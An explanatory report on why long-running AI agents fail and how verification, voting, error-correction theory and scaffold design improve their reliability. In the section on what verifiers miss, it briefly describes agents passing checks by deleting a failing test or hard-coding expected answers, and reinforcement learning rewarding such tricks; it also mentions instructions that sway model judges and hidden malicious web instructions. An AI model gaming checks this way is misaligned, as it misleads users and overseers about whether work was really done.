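The GPT-5 row isn't comparable with the others because GPT-5 used a different scaffold on different tasks, and its records contained no screenshots, which made recoveries harder to confirm. The two Claude models, released about seven months apart, attempted the same collection of tasks. If they had made errors equally often, the newer model's better recovery alone would have let it complete tasks about 1.6 times longer. These models are old by late-2026 standards, so current agents may well recover more often.

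Agents completed the task 60% of the time when they recovered from all their errors, 21% when they recovered from none, and 18% when they recovered from only some. A single unrepaired error is evidently enough to ruin many tasks, which is the assumption behind the chain formula. Partial recovery may have been no better than none because a run must have at least two errors to recover from only some of them, while many of the runs with no recovery may have had just one. Easy tasks probably make both recovery and success more likely, so the 60% doesn't measure how much recovery itself helped.

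After recovering from an error, agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type in that run, but only 48% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agents reused what had worked. But the comparison includes only errors that came after a successful recovery, so the agent had already shown it could fix errors of the same type. Recovering from an error also did not always keep agents from making the same type of error again.

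Smaller models do much worse. *ReflectPO* (2026) used a stronger model to judge runs by Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks of long conversations with tool calls. Qwen3-8B made at least one error in 79% of runs on one benchmark and 96% on the other. It later repaired 19% of its faulty steps, and it repaired every error in only 14% of the runs that had any.

Knowing which errors an agent won't fix alone would help people or other programs decide when to step in. Duan and colleagues trained a system to predict this from the few steps leading up to the error. It identified 59% to 75% of the unrepaired errors, depending on the agent. They didn't test whether stepping in at those moments would have prevented the run from failing.

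### When checking is easier than producing

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A sudoku takes perhaps an hour to solve, but the solution takes a minute to check. Programmers can run a test in seconds on code that took days to write, and a proof checker can confirm that every line of a formal proof follows from the rules, no matter how hard the proof was to find. When such a check is available, an agent can keep trying until an answer passes.

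Checking a solution can be easier than finding one, but language models don't automatically benefit from this when they do the checking themselves. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with graph coloring, where the task is to color the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Checking a coloring only requires looking at each connection once. GPT-4 was no better at this than at finding colorings, and letting it criticize its own work lowered its score, because it sometimes failed to recognize a correct coloring and went on to a wrong one. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that if a model answers by retrieving something similar from its training data, the logical difficulty of the task doesn't affect its performance.

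Lu and colleagues measured how much a model gains from using another model as its verifier. Suppose a solver keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the share of accepted answers that are right approaches the verifier's precision, which is the proportion of right answers among those it accepts. The benefit is therefore

$$\text{Gain} = \text{Precision} - \text{Solver accuracy}$$

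If a solver is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, 82% of the accepted answers are right (0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12)), a gain of 22 points. If the verifier accepts 80% of wrong answers, the gain shrinks to 3 points.

Across 37 models and nine sets of problems, verification helped most in mathematics and logic, and less in tasks that depend on knowledge. A plausible reason is that the steps of a calculation are all there to check, but more reasoning can't confirm a date the model hasn't learned. A search engine can help with the date, as it did in CRITIC's tests.

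Other work is hard for anyone to check. A reader can verify the visitor figure in the Milford grant application but can't test whether the application is persuasive, and the funder's decision may take months. Taste varies between people, so checking first requires knowing whose taste matters. Sometimes the user doesn't know what they want until they see a draft they dislike. An agent can't resolve that by checking its work more carefully. Asking the user a question may be the easiest repair, but AutoGPT's prompt prohibited it.

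### Kambhampati's case for outside verifiers

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, concluded from results like the graph-coloring test that language models should propose solutions and other programs should check them. He and his colleagues call this arrangement LLM-Modulo. The model drafts a plan, a set of critics checks it, and the errors they find go into the next prompt until a plan passes. At least some critics are sound, meaning that they never approve an incorrect plan. Any plan that passes is therefore correct by the critics' standards, however unreliable the model is. But the loop can't ensure that a plan ever passes, because the model has to propose a correct one first.

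The evidence at the time strongly supported Kambhampati's view. In one set of tests, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. On a larger set of puzzles about stacking blocks, GPT-4 solved 34% when given one worked example, but only 4% when the researchers gave the same actions and objects misleading names. Names don't affect ordinary planning software, so Kambhampati took the drop as a sign that the model was recalling similar plans rather than working one out. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) argues that further training on plans only adds to what the model can recall.

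The claim that language models can't plan is now out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems in eight areas, including block puzzles with up to 477 blocks. Without tools, GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planner solved 234, with 30 minutes per problem. Gemini still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the names. Some of the models' valid plans had hundreds of steps.

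A verifier is still necessary despite these results. Corrêa and colleagues used the program VAL to check every plan and discarded the invalid ones. Gemini failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and without VAL, a user would have no sure way to tell its valid plans from its invalid ones. The language models also needed vastly more computing power than the conventional planner. Kambhampati was wrong about how well language models would plan, but his advice to check their plans with something more reliable still holds wherever mistakes could do serious harm.

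Another objection is that the advice may not apply widely. VAL needs someone to write a formal description of every action, including when it is possible and what it changes, and nobody has done this for applying for a museum grant. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that tasks such as essay writing have no such verifier. For other tasks, they suggest that language models could help draft the descriptions and people could check them, but any mistake left in a description would make the verifier wrong too.

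Training can also do part of what a verifier does. Kambhampati and colleagues wrote that there was no reason to expect useful self-criticism unless models were trained on corrections as well as correct answers. SCoRe did something close to that, and so does the training of reasoning models. Both need an outside check only during training, and the model can then use what it has learned where no check exists. Kambhampati remains skeptical about what reasoning models have learned, and he calls their written reasoning "mumblings", according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). In 2025 his lab replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and its performance on a formal task didn't suffer. If that holds more generally, a convincing check in a model's written reasoning is not a good reason to accept its answer.

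### What verifiers miss

A sound verifier guarantees only the properties it checks. A program's tests cover a limited number of inputs, and the program may fail on any of the others. ChatDev's chess program compiled but still allowed illegal moves.

Incomplete tests do the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 5% of the time, and its tests pass every right solution and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 right solutions and 95 wrong ones pass. If the agent keeps trying until something passes, it will deliver a wrong solution about two times in three. If a better model solved the problem 80% of the time, about 98% of the solutions that passed the same tests would be right.

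Repeated attempts also favor any output that passes the check, whether or not it does what the user wanted. An agent told to make a failing test pass could fix the program, but it could also delete the test or write code that returns the expected answer for that one input. If the museum's grant application had to include a source for every figure, the agent could satisfy the rule by linking to the wrong Milford museum. Reinforcement learning can make this worse because it rewards whatever passed the check during training, including tricks its designers didn't foresee. Hiding some of the tests from the agent helps against code written to fit known inputs, but it doesn't help with a requirement that the hidden tests also leave out.

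Where no test exists, developers often use another language model as the judge. It can assess an essay or a plan, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent. Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of models from other families. The more similar the solver and verifier were, the less the checking helped. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or closely related models. This may be partly because strong reasoning models already check their work as they go, so the mistakes left in their final answers are ones they can't detect.

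Model judges are also easy to influence. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, models adopted a false claim from an outside source at most 3.3% of the time, but a single instruction to trust the claim without verifying it removed this resistance. An agent's transcript can contain such text by accident, as when an earlier step recorded a figure as "confirmed". A judge that reads the whole transcript may accept the figure for the same reason the agent did, while one that sees only the finished work and the original sources has to look the figure up again.

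## Redundancy, voting and the reach of error-correction theory

An agent can work out an answer several times and compare the results, without needing a test, a proof checker or a person who knows the right answer. Engineers have long used this kind of redundancy to protect messages and machines. Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, unreliable parts can form a system that almost never fails. Whether agents need a new theory depends largely on how often they meet those conditions.

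### Three classical results

Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) concerns messages sent over a noisy channel, such as a telephone line that sometimes turns a 0 into a 1. The simplest protection is repetition. If the line flips 1% of digits at random and the sender transmits every digit three times, a receiver who takes the majority of each three gets only about 0.03% of digits wrong, but the message takes three times as long. Pushing the error rate towards zero this way requires more and more repetitions, which slows transmission without limit.

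Shannon proved that better codes avoid this. Every channel has a capacity, and at any speed below it there are codes that make the chance of an error as small as the sender likes. If the line flips each digit independently with probability $q$, the capacity in useful digits per digit sent is

$$C = 1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

At a flip rate of 1%, the capacity is 0.92, so only about 8% of the transmission needs to go to protection. The theorem assumes that the sender and receiver agreed on a code beforehand and that their equipment works perfectly. It also covers only whether the right symbols arrive. Shannon wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem".

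John von Neumann dropped the assumption of perfect equipment in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). He asked whether a computer could be reliable if every part of it sometimes failed, including the parts meant to catch failures. As *Programs as Singularities* (2025) summarizes his method, the machine performs each step several times independently and takes a majority vote. Suppose that three copies of a signal are each wrong with probability $\eta$, and that the part that takes the vote gives the opposite of the true majority with probability $\epsilon$. The result is then wrong with probability

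$$\eta' = \epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3)$$

If the voting part fails 1% of the time and the copies are wrong 5% of the time, one vote reduces the error rate to 1.7%, and further votes hold it near 1% however long the computation runs. This works only if the voting part's failure rate, $\epsilon$, is below 1/6. Above that, repeated voting drives the error rate to one half, which is no better than a coin toss. Von Neumann's construction needed parts that failed less than about 0.7% of the time. Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that 1/6 is the exact limit for circuits of three-input parts in which each output feeds only one other part.

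Leonard Schulman's *Coding for Interactive Communication* (1996) comes closest to an agent's situation because it deals with conversations in which each message depends on the ones before it, so an early error could make every later message wrong. Schulman proved that two parties can carry out any conversation of $T$ one-digit messages over a noisy line with a number of transmissions proportional to $T$, and that their chance of failure shrinks exponentially as $T$ grows. Each transmission depends on everything its sender has sent so far, so after an error, later transmissions stop making sense to the receiver. The parties then return to the last point they agree on and continue from there. The method works even if an opponent corrupts up to one transmission in 240.

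Schulman's theorem shows that a process need not fail just because each step builds on earlier ones. But it applies to parties who follow a protocol that determines the correct message at every point, and who lose only time by going back.

### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied redundancy to each step a language model took. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier tests, reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution began to fail when the puzzle had more than five or six disks.

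MAKER handles each move as follows:

1. The scaffold prompts the model with the rules, a method for choosing moves, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The prompt leaves out the rest of the history, so the model can't pick up a pattern of earlier mistakes.
2. The model replies with one move and the position it leads to.
3. The scaffold discards any reply that runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format.
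4. It collects replies until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other, then puts the winning position into the next prompt.

The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model not specially trained for reasoning, and $k$ was 3. Every move was correct. *Ingest*, a summary of the paper, puts the cost at about $3,500, or a third of a cent per move.

The chance that such a vote succeeds follows from a short argument. Suppose that each reply is right with probability $p$ and that all wrong replies give the same answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, with $w$ wrong votes and $w+k$ right ones. Its probability is $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$. Now swap every vote, so that the wrong answer wins. The probability of this mirror image is $p^w(1-p)^{w+k}$, which is smaller by a factor of $(p/(1-p))^k$, whatever $w$ is. Every way of winning has a mirror image, so the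 right answer is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely to win as the wrong one, and

$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect run. The table shows the results for a model that gets 99% of moves right.

| Lead required ($k$) | Chance that a move goes wrong | Chance of a perfect run | Average votes per move |
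|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

Going from a lead of three to a lead of four raises the cost by a third and turns probable failure into near-certain success. Each extra vote in the required lead makes mistakes 99 times rarer, so the agent can do a task about 99 times as long with the same reliability. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In the experiment, the model got about one move in 1,000 wrong when its replies were short. The formula gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run at that error rate with $k = 3$.

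Voting on single moves matters because two replies count as agreeing only if they match exactly. A model that gets 99% of moves right would write out 1,000 moves without a mistake only about once in 23,000 attempts. By the paper's formula, voting on 1,000-move stretches would cost roughly 20,000 times as much as voting on single moves.

Meyerson and colleagues discarded long replies because the model tended to produce them when its reasoning had gone wrong. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. In one of them, the model treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 was on top of it. It therefore found three legal moves, although its instructions specified exactly one, and repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Such replies were too rare to change the average error rate much, but they made it more common for the first two votes on the same move to both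 be wrong, which is when voting works worst.

Move 10,241 took 18 votes. In the wrong replies, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. The right answer eventually pulled ahead, but Meyerson and colleagues found no apparent reason why a few positions were so much harder than others.

### When the voters share a mistake

MAKER's task suited voting unusually well because people supplied the solution method, every move had exactly one right answer, and a short list of numbers described the whole situation. Cognizant, which employs most of the researchers, announced the work in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025). The announcement presents reliability as a problem of system design rather than model size, but it also describes MAKER as carrying out a known plan.

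The formula also implies that voting lowers accuracy when $p$ is below one half. If a model gets a particular step right 40% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its chance of getting that step right to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to 2%. One such step in a million is enough to make most runs fail, however accurate the model is on the others.

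Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in a much shorter puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two rows of $n$ pieces along a line by sliding and jumping them, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. OpenAI's o4-mini was given the solution method and made one move per call, much as in MAKER. With $n = 11$, or 143 moves, voting with a lead of three raised the success rate from 14% to 76%. With $n = 12$, or 168 moves, voting raised it only from zero to 16%. The model was nearly always right in most positions but wrong more than half the time in a few. Pushkin and Abbé did not discard suspicious replies as MAKER does, but they doubt this would catch mistakes the model makes confidently.

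Their remedy makes the steps less isolated from each other. When the votes on a move disagree, the model writes out eight moves from the current position and from the one before it. A bad move may then lead to a contradiction that the model can detect. This raised the success rate to 56% with 12 pieces and reached 76% with 13. But the remedy starts only when the votes disagree, so it misses mistakes that all the votes share.

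The difficult positions mostly differed between models, which suggests having several models vote. On other tasks, however, models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. In a collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

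Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, since two models that both gave the correct answer would count as making the same mistake. Accurate models also mostly miss hard questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong option. Even if either explanation is right, voting is no more useful on the questions where people need it most.

Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test on the Colombian legal system in which the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes couldn't identify which one was right.

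Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a simple formula for how much correlation weakens a vote. If $n$ voters have correlation $\gamma$ between any two of them, their combined vote varies as much as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. A further result concerns situations that make most of the voters wrong at once. If 3% of questions are like that, a large vote will be wrong about 3% of the time, and adding more voters won't help. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) draws a practical conclusion from similar mathematics. With a large budget, running many copies beats giving one agent more time to think only if the copies' shared failures are rarer than the mistakes the single agent would make however long it thought.

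Whole runs are even harder to combine than answers. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that majority voting over repeated runs added at most two percentage points on 200 agent tasks, while earlier work on single answers found gains of 5 to 17 points. An early wrong action often led the agent to the same wrong result each time. Disagreement between runs was still a useful warning, because an agent was more likely to have failed a task if its answers were inconsistent.

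### Taking the method beyond puzzles

Meyerson and colleagues ran a preliminary trial on multiplication in which GPT-4.1 mini had to find the steps as well as carry them out. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the pieces and combined the results. With enough votes, the system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. The trial was still limited to problems with only one right answer.

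Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, applied the idea to business tasks such as processing financial documents, directing customer-support requests and analyzing contracts. Their company, Lyzr, sells agent software. Their system divides a job into small actions and gives each action to several models. It can't require identical wording, so it uses embeddings to group the replies by meaning and takes an answer from the largest group. When the vote is close, it adds voters, up to 13.

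If each model is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote of five is wrong about 0.1% of the time. Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million actions with the larger votes, which they call a 14,700-fold improvement. Dividing the assumed 5% by 3.4 per million gives the same figure, so it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from counting real errors. Confirming such a rate directly would require checking at least a million actions against known answers. Correlated errors would make the true rate much higher. If all the models misread one contract clause in a thousand in the same way, at least 1,000 errors per million would remain.

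Their definition of a suitable action also excludes most open-ended work. The input must determine a single correct output, and someone must be able to judge objectively whether an output is correct. This fits pulling the renewal date out of a contract, but not writing the Milford museum's grant application. Good drafts might have little in common, and voting would favor the most typical draft, which isn't necessarily the most persuasive.

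Dividing open-ended work can also lose information. A Towers of Hanoi position fits on one line, so the next agent gets everything it needs, but a research project has no such complete summary. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) examined 600 records of research agents. When a web search returned a single result, the agent's next message referred to it 57% of the time. The paper also estimates, from transcripts that Cemri and colleagues had labeled, that about one in 16 instructions from one agent to another led to work that missed the point. Together, these figures imply that adding a layer of agents between the searches and the final report loses nearly half of the findings.

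The estimate is probably too pessimistic, because an agent that ignores an irrelevant search result hasn't lost anything, and He counts a misunderstood instruction as a total loss. The estimate also leaves out a benefit of dividing the work. A mistake in the main agent's context can affect everything that comes later, but a mistake in a temporary helper's context disappears with the helper unless it gets into the summary.

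### What the theorems assume

The classical results and MAKER's formula depend on roughly the same assumptions:

- There is a definite right answer, such as the digit that the sender transmitted or the next move in a known solution.
- Faults are mostly independent, or at least limited in number, so the correct copies outweigh the faulty ones.
- The system can compare answers before acting on them, or return to a state it knows to be good.

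Voting can't correct a misread goal if every copy of the agent misreads it the same way. Suppose the user in the Milford example wanted to know how many different people had visited the museum, but the agent looked up the number of tickets sold. Ten copies would probably make the same mistake, and the vote would favor the wrong number. Shannon's theory can't help because the request was already ambiguous when the user sent it. Redundancy can still help, but the user has to supply it, by giving an example of the desired result or answering a question from the agent.

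Shared false beliefs break the assumption of independence. Ten copies of the Milford agent that ran the same search would all see the museum in the wrong town at the top of the results. Randomness in the model's replies makes the copies differ a little, but they still rely on the same evidence. Starting some copies at the town's official website and others at the museum's annual report would probably help more than adding another hundred that ran the same search.

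Irreversible actions are a problem for methods that correct errors by returning to an earlier state. Schulman's two parties can always go back because nothing they say has any effect outside the conversation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which an agent changed the outside world only twice, by renaming an account and by sending a message to the wrong person. Voting could still have caught the mistake if the scaffold had compared several copies' choices of recipient before sending the message and most of them had chosen the right person. Voting on just those two actions would have required little extra computation.

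### The case for new theory

Classical theory sets no limit on how reliably an agent can carry out a vague request, because none of its theorems account for vagueness. Agent research is arguably in a similar position to telephone engineering before 1948. Engineers knew how to reduce errors by repeating messages and using better equipment, but they did not know that they could keep reducing them without transmitting more and more slowly. Shannon proved that they could, up to a limiting rate, and engineers spent decades looking for practical codes that came close to it. A comparable theorem about agents might show that agents built on today's models could be much more reliable than any so far.

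Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik make the most developed proposal of this kind in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026). They point out that people design groups of agents by trial and error, adding checkers and changing which agents communicate until a benchmark score rises. In their theory, a task consists of many small true-or-false claims, such as the steps of a proof. Some agents judge single claims, and others test whether several claims hold together. A test that confirms three steps are all sound settles each one, including any that no agent could judge alone. If the test fails, it identifies the faulty step only when the other two are already known to be sound.

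Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik apply this rule repeatedly to calculate what share of the claims in a very large network will remain unsettled, and how reliable the agents must be for nearly all of them to be settled. The method comes from the study of low-density parity-check codes, which are error-correcting codes that also use many small, overlapping tests. The existing theorems didn't carry over directly because a passed test in the new theory gives more information than a failed one, so the analysis required new mathematics. The results could help designers decide whether to pay for better agents, better tests or more reliable communication between agents.

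The theory leaves out confident mistakes and failures that several agents share, a large gap that its inventors acknowledge. It assumes that an agent may fail to answer, a test may time out and a message may get lost, but that any verdict the network receives is correct. Missing answers are relatively easy to handle because the scaffold can detect them. The theory does not cover the Milford agent's false figure, BabyAGI's invented weather forecast or the contract clause that every model misreads.

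A theory of shared mistakes would probably be more valuable. Nobody can yet predict which steps a given model will consistently get wrong, as MAKER's move 10,241 shows, and Meyerson and colleagues describe this as an open problem for machine learning in general. If designers could predict those steps, they would know where voting is safe and where they need a different kind of check.

### The case against

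The opposing argument is that existing theory works well wherever its assumptions hold, and that no theorem could compensate where they fail. Most of Aksu's results come from much older tools, including Bayes' rule and Condorcet's eighteenth-century theorem on juries. One result compares voting with verification. Suppose a model is right 55% of the time and a checker accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. An answer that passes five such checks is right about 99.9% of the time, while voting would need about 1,400 replies to guarantee the same reliability. However, the checks have to make their mistakes independently, which is the same difficulty that voting faces.

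Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested checkpointing, another old idea, on the recent model GPT-6 Astra in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*. Operators of long computations have for decades saved the state at intervals and gone back to the last good copy when something went wrong. Longer intervals mean fewer checks but more repeated work after a failure. If a check takes as much work as $c$ steps and each step fails with probability $\epsilon$, the interval that minimizes total work is about $\sqrt{c/\epsilon}$ steps when both $c$ and $\epsilon$ are small.

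The model performed 16 steps of arithmetic with very large numbers, each using the previous result. It got about 4.9% of steps wrong, and only 51 of 100 unchecked chains came out right. From the measured error rate and the overhead of each check, Zhao and colleagues predicted that checking every four steps would be most efficient. With checks at that interval, 99 of 100 new chains came out right, using the predicted number of model calls, about 25 per chain. The formula therefore made accurate predictions about a frontier model. But an ordinary program could check each four-step segment exactly, which is possible for few real tasks. The error rate also varied sharply between positions in the chains, so the assumption that every step is equally risky was false even here.

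Aksu also shows that however many checks an agent combines, if they all use the same evidence, they can't be more reliable than the best possible judgment based on that evidence. This rules out any future theory that would give agents a general method for finding all their own mistakes without outside help, because no method can tell a right answer from a wrong one if everything the agent can observe is the same in both cases.

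The limit leaves room for improvement, because agents often fail to use the evidence they have. The Milford agent had read that the museum gets 6,000 visitors a year. BabyAGI couldn't have produced a correct forecast without weather data, but the absence of that data from its prompts was reason enough not to give a forecast. A better method of weighing evidence could have prevented both mistakes, and so could training that made the model better at noticing contradictions. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer a new theory over more training.

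The history of computing also gives some reason to doubt that theory has to come first. McCourt (2026) notes in *Fault-tolerant foundation models* that researchers largely set von Neumann's problem aside once digital hardware had become almost free of errors. Manufacturers made the parts so reliable that most computers never needed his elaborate redundancy. Language models might not need it either if their error rates keep falling. The comparison works best for slips in carrying out a known procedure, like the ones MAKER corrects. It is little evidence about failures such as misreading a goal or believing false search results, because transistors do neither.

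## Fixes made in the software around the model

Programmers fixed many of AutoGPT's faults with ordinary software, without new theory. Models were improving at the same time, so only careful comparisons can show how much the software contributed. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) sorts the fixes into guides, which steer an agent before it acts, and sensors, which check its work afterwards.

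### What each repair prevents

A limit on steps, time or money stops a looping agent from running up a large bill, but it doesn't make the agent more likely to succeed. The scaffold in Fan, Zhang and colleagues' *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) ends every run after 300 steps at most. Loop detection gives the agent a chance to try something else. The same scaffold counts how many times in a row the model has called one tool with identical inputs. After five such calls, it adds a reminder to change approach, and after eight identical failures it ends the run. This check misses an agent that repeats a search with one word changed each time.

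AutoGPT left a command's inputs to the model, but current scaffolds give every tool a schema that defines its inputs and their types, so the scaffold can reject a malformed call before running it. A schema doesn't check whether a file exists, so a call naming an invented file, such as Chen's "daughter_preferences.txt", would pass. Tools for listing and searching files help more with that problem, as does a rule in Fan and colleagues' scaffold that the model must read an existing file before changing it.

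When a tool fails, the scaffold passes the error to the model as the result of the step, and the run continues. How much this helps depends on the wording of the error. The agent that tried to fetch a tweet got only "403: Unauthorized". A message like "This page requires a login, and you have no tool for logging in" would have left the agent less to work out.

A written plan addresses forgetting and drift. In newer scaffolds, the model updates a stored task list instead of writing a new plan in every reply, as it did in AutoGPT. The scaffold adds the current list to every prompt. A progress file serves the same purpose across sessions, since an agent starting with an empty context window can read what earlier agents finished.

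Automatic tests catch mistakes sooner. Fan and colleagues' scaffold checks each Python file as soon as the model edits it and reports any syntax errors or undefined names, so the model can fix them before building on them. A scaffold can also keep a run from ending until the program's own tests pass. This often stops the model from declaring success too early, but only when the tests can detect the problem. If a mistake has already spread, the agent can return to a saved state. Coding agents mostly do this with Git, which stores successive versions of a set of files.

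Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do before anyone notices. Fan and colleagues' scaffold rejects any file path outside the project folder, then sorts each remaining action into allow, ask or deny. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes a service that runs agents for customers. The service takes the stricter measure of keeping passwords and access tokens outside the sandbox, the isolated environment where the model's code runs. A web page with hidden malicious instructions may still mislead the model, but the model's code can't read the tokens.

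An agent can ask for a person's approval only before payments, deletions and outgoing messages, where a mistake would be permanent. This takes less of the person's attention than AutoGPT's pause before every command. It might have saved the Milford grant application. No limit, schema or error message would have flagged the false visitor figure, but someone from the museum who read the draft before it was sent would probably have noticed it.

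### One request, from prompt to program

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, describes a scaffold for coding work that lasts hours or days. According to a conference page from AI Engineer, a first agent uses the user's request to create a list of features, a progress file, a Git repository and a script that starts the program, all kept on disk. A flag for each feature records whether it passes its tests. Another agent then builds one feature at a time. If work stops overnight, the next morning's agent can continue without the previous day's conversation by reading the progress file, starting the program and picking a feature that doesn't pass yet.

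Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), by Prithvi Rajasekaran, follows a later version through a single request. Rajasekaran asked for a program for making retro video games, with editors for levels and characters and a mode for playing the result. The model was Claude Opus 4.5, in three roles:

1. A planner expanded the one-sentence request into a specification with 16 features, spread over ten rounds of work. It left out technical details, because a wrong detail at this stage would have affected everything built on it.
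2. Before each round, a builder proposed what it would make and how to test it. A tester reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed. The agreement for the third round had 27 criteria.
3. The builder wrote the code, saved versions in Git and reviewed its own work.
4. The tester opened the running program in a browser and clicked through it as a user would. It graded the round on functionality, depth, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the round failed.
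5. The builder received the tester's list of faults and worked on them.

A single agent given the same request wrote a program that looked right at first, but the characters in the game didn't respond to the controls, and no error message showed why. The full scaffold's version was playable but still had faults, including a wall too high to jump over.

The full scaffold also cost more than 20 times as much. The comparison used one run of each, so it can't separate the effect of the three roles from the effect of the larger budget. A single agent with the same budget might have repaired its game, but it would first have had to discover that the game was broken, which was the tester's job in the full scaffold.

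After Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran removed parts of the scaffold one at a time. Rajasekaran dropped the division into rounds because the new model could build for more than two hours without it, but kept the planner because the builder attempted less when it worked from the raw request. Rajasekaran also kept the tester, but moved its examination of the program to after the build. Building music production software with this setup took about four hours and cost about $124. In its first report, the tester noted that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. In its second, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

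Other scaffolds run many coding agents at once. In Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini had 16 agents work on shared code to produce a compiler that can compile the Linux kernel. Compilers suit this approach well because other programs provide plenty of tests for them.

### Surviving a crash

Some tasks take weeks, and the agent spends most of that time waiting. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, describes an agent that keeps a manufacturer supplied with parts. When a part runs low, the agent gets quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places an order, and waits three weeks for the goods. The server it runs on may restart several times before the goods arrive.

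Durable execution is a way of writing programs so that they can recover from a crash. The system running the program records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, it restarts the program from the beginning, but uses the recorded results instead of repeating those steps. The program soon gets back to where it was, with the same quotes and the same approval. For an agent, the record also has to include the model's replies, because a model that gets the same prompt twice may choose a different supplier the second time.

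A small engine demonstrated on morling.dev logs what it is about to do before each step and adds the result afterwards. When a program crashed at its third step and was run again, the engine took the first two results from the log and resumed at the third.

That leaves a gap between the action and the record of its result. Suppose the server crashes just after the supplier accepts the order. The log shows that the agent meant to order, but not whether the order went through. Retrying may bring the manufacturer two deliveries, and not retrying may bring none. Systems of this kind normally retry, so a step happens at least once and possibly twice. tianpan.co's *Durable Agents* (2026) warns of the same danger with ordinary job queues, where a repeated job can refund or charge a customer twice. A plain queue also restarts the agent from its first step, so the user pays for the same model calls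 twice.

Even without a crash, a lost connection can leave it unclear whether an agent's request arrived. Loop & Retry's *The timeout that might have worked* (2026) advises programmers to treat a timeout as an unknown, not a failure, and to check whether the action took effect before repeating it. For example, the stock agent could search the supplier's open orders. Programmers can also make the action idempotent, so that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. If each order carries a unique number, the supplier's system can ignore the second copy, provided the supplier has built it to do so.

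Durable execution doesn't make the agent's decisions right. If the agent misreads a stock report and orders 1,000 parts where 100 were enough, durable execution will preserve the order through any number of crashes. The saved record can also go out of date while the agent waits. Prakash notes that a supplier may raise the price after the agent has ordered. Unlike restoring a saved state, as with Git, which returns an agent to a point before a mistake, durable execution keeps the mistake and continues from there.

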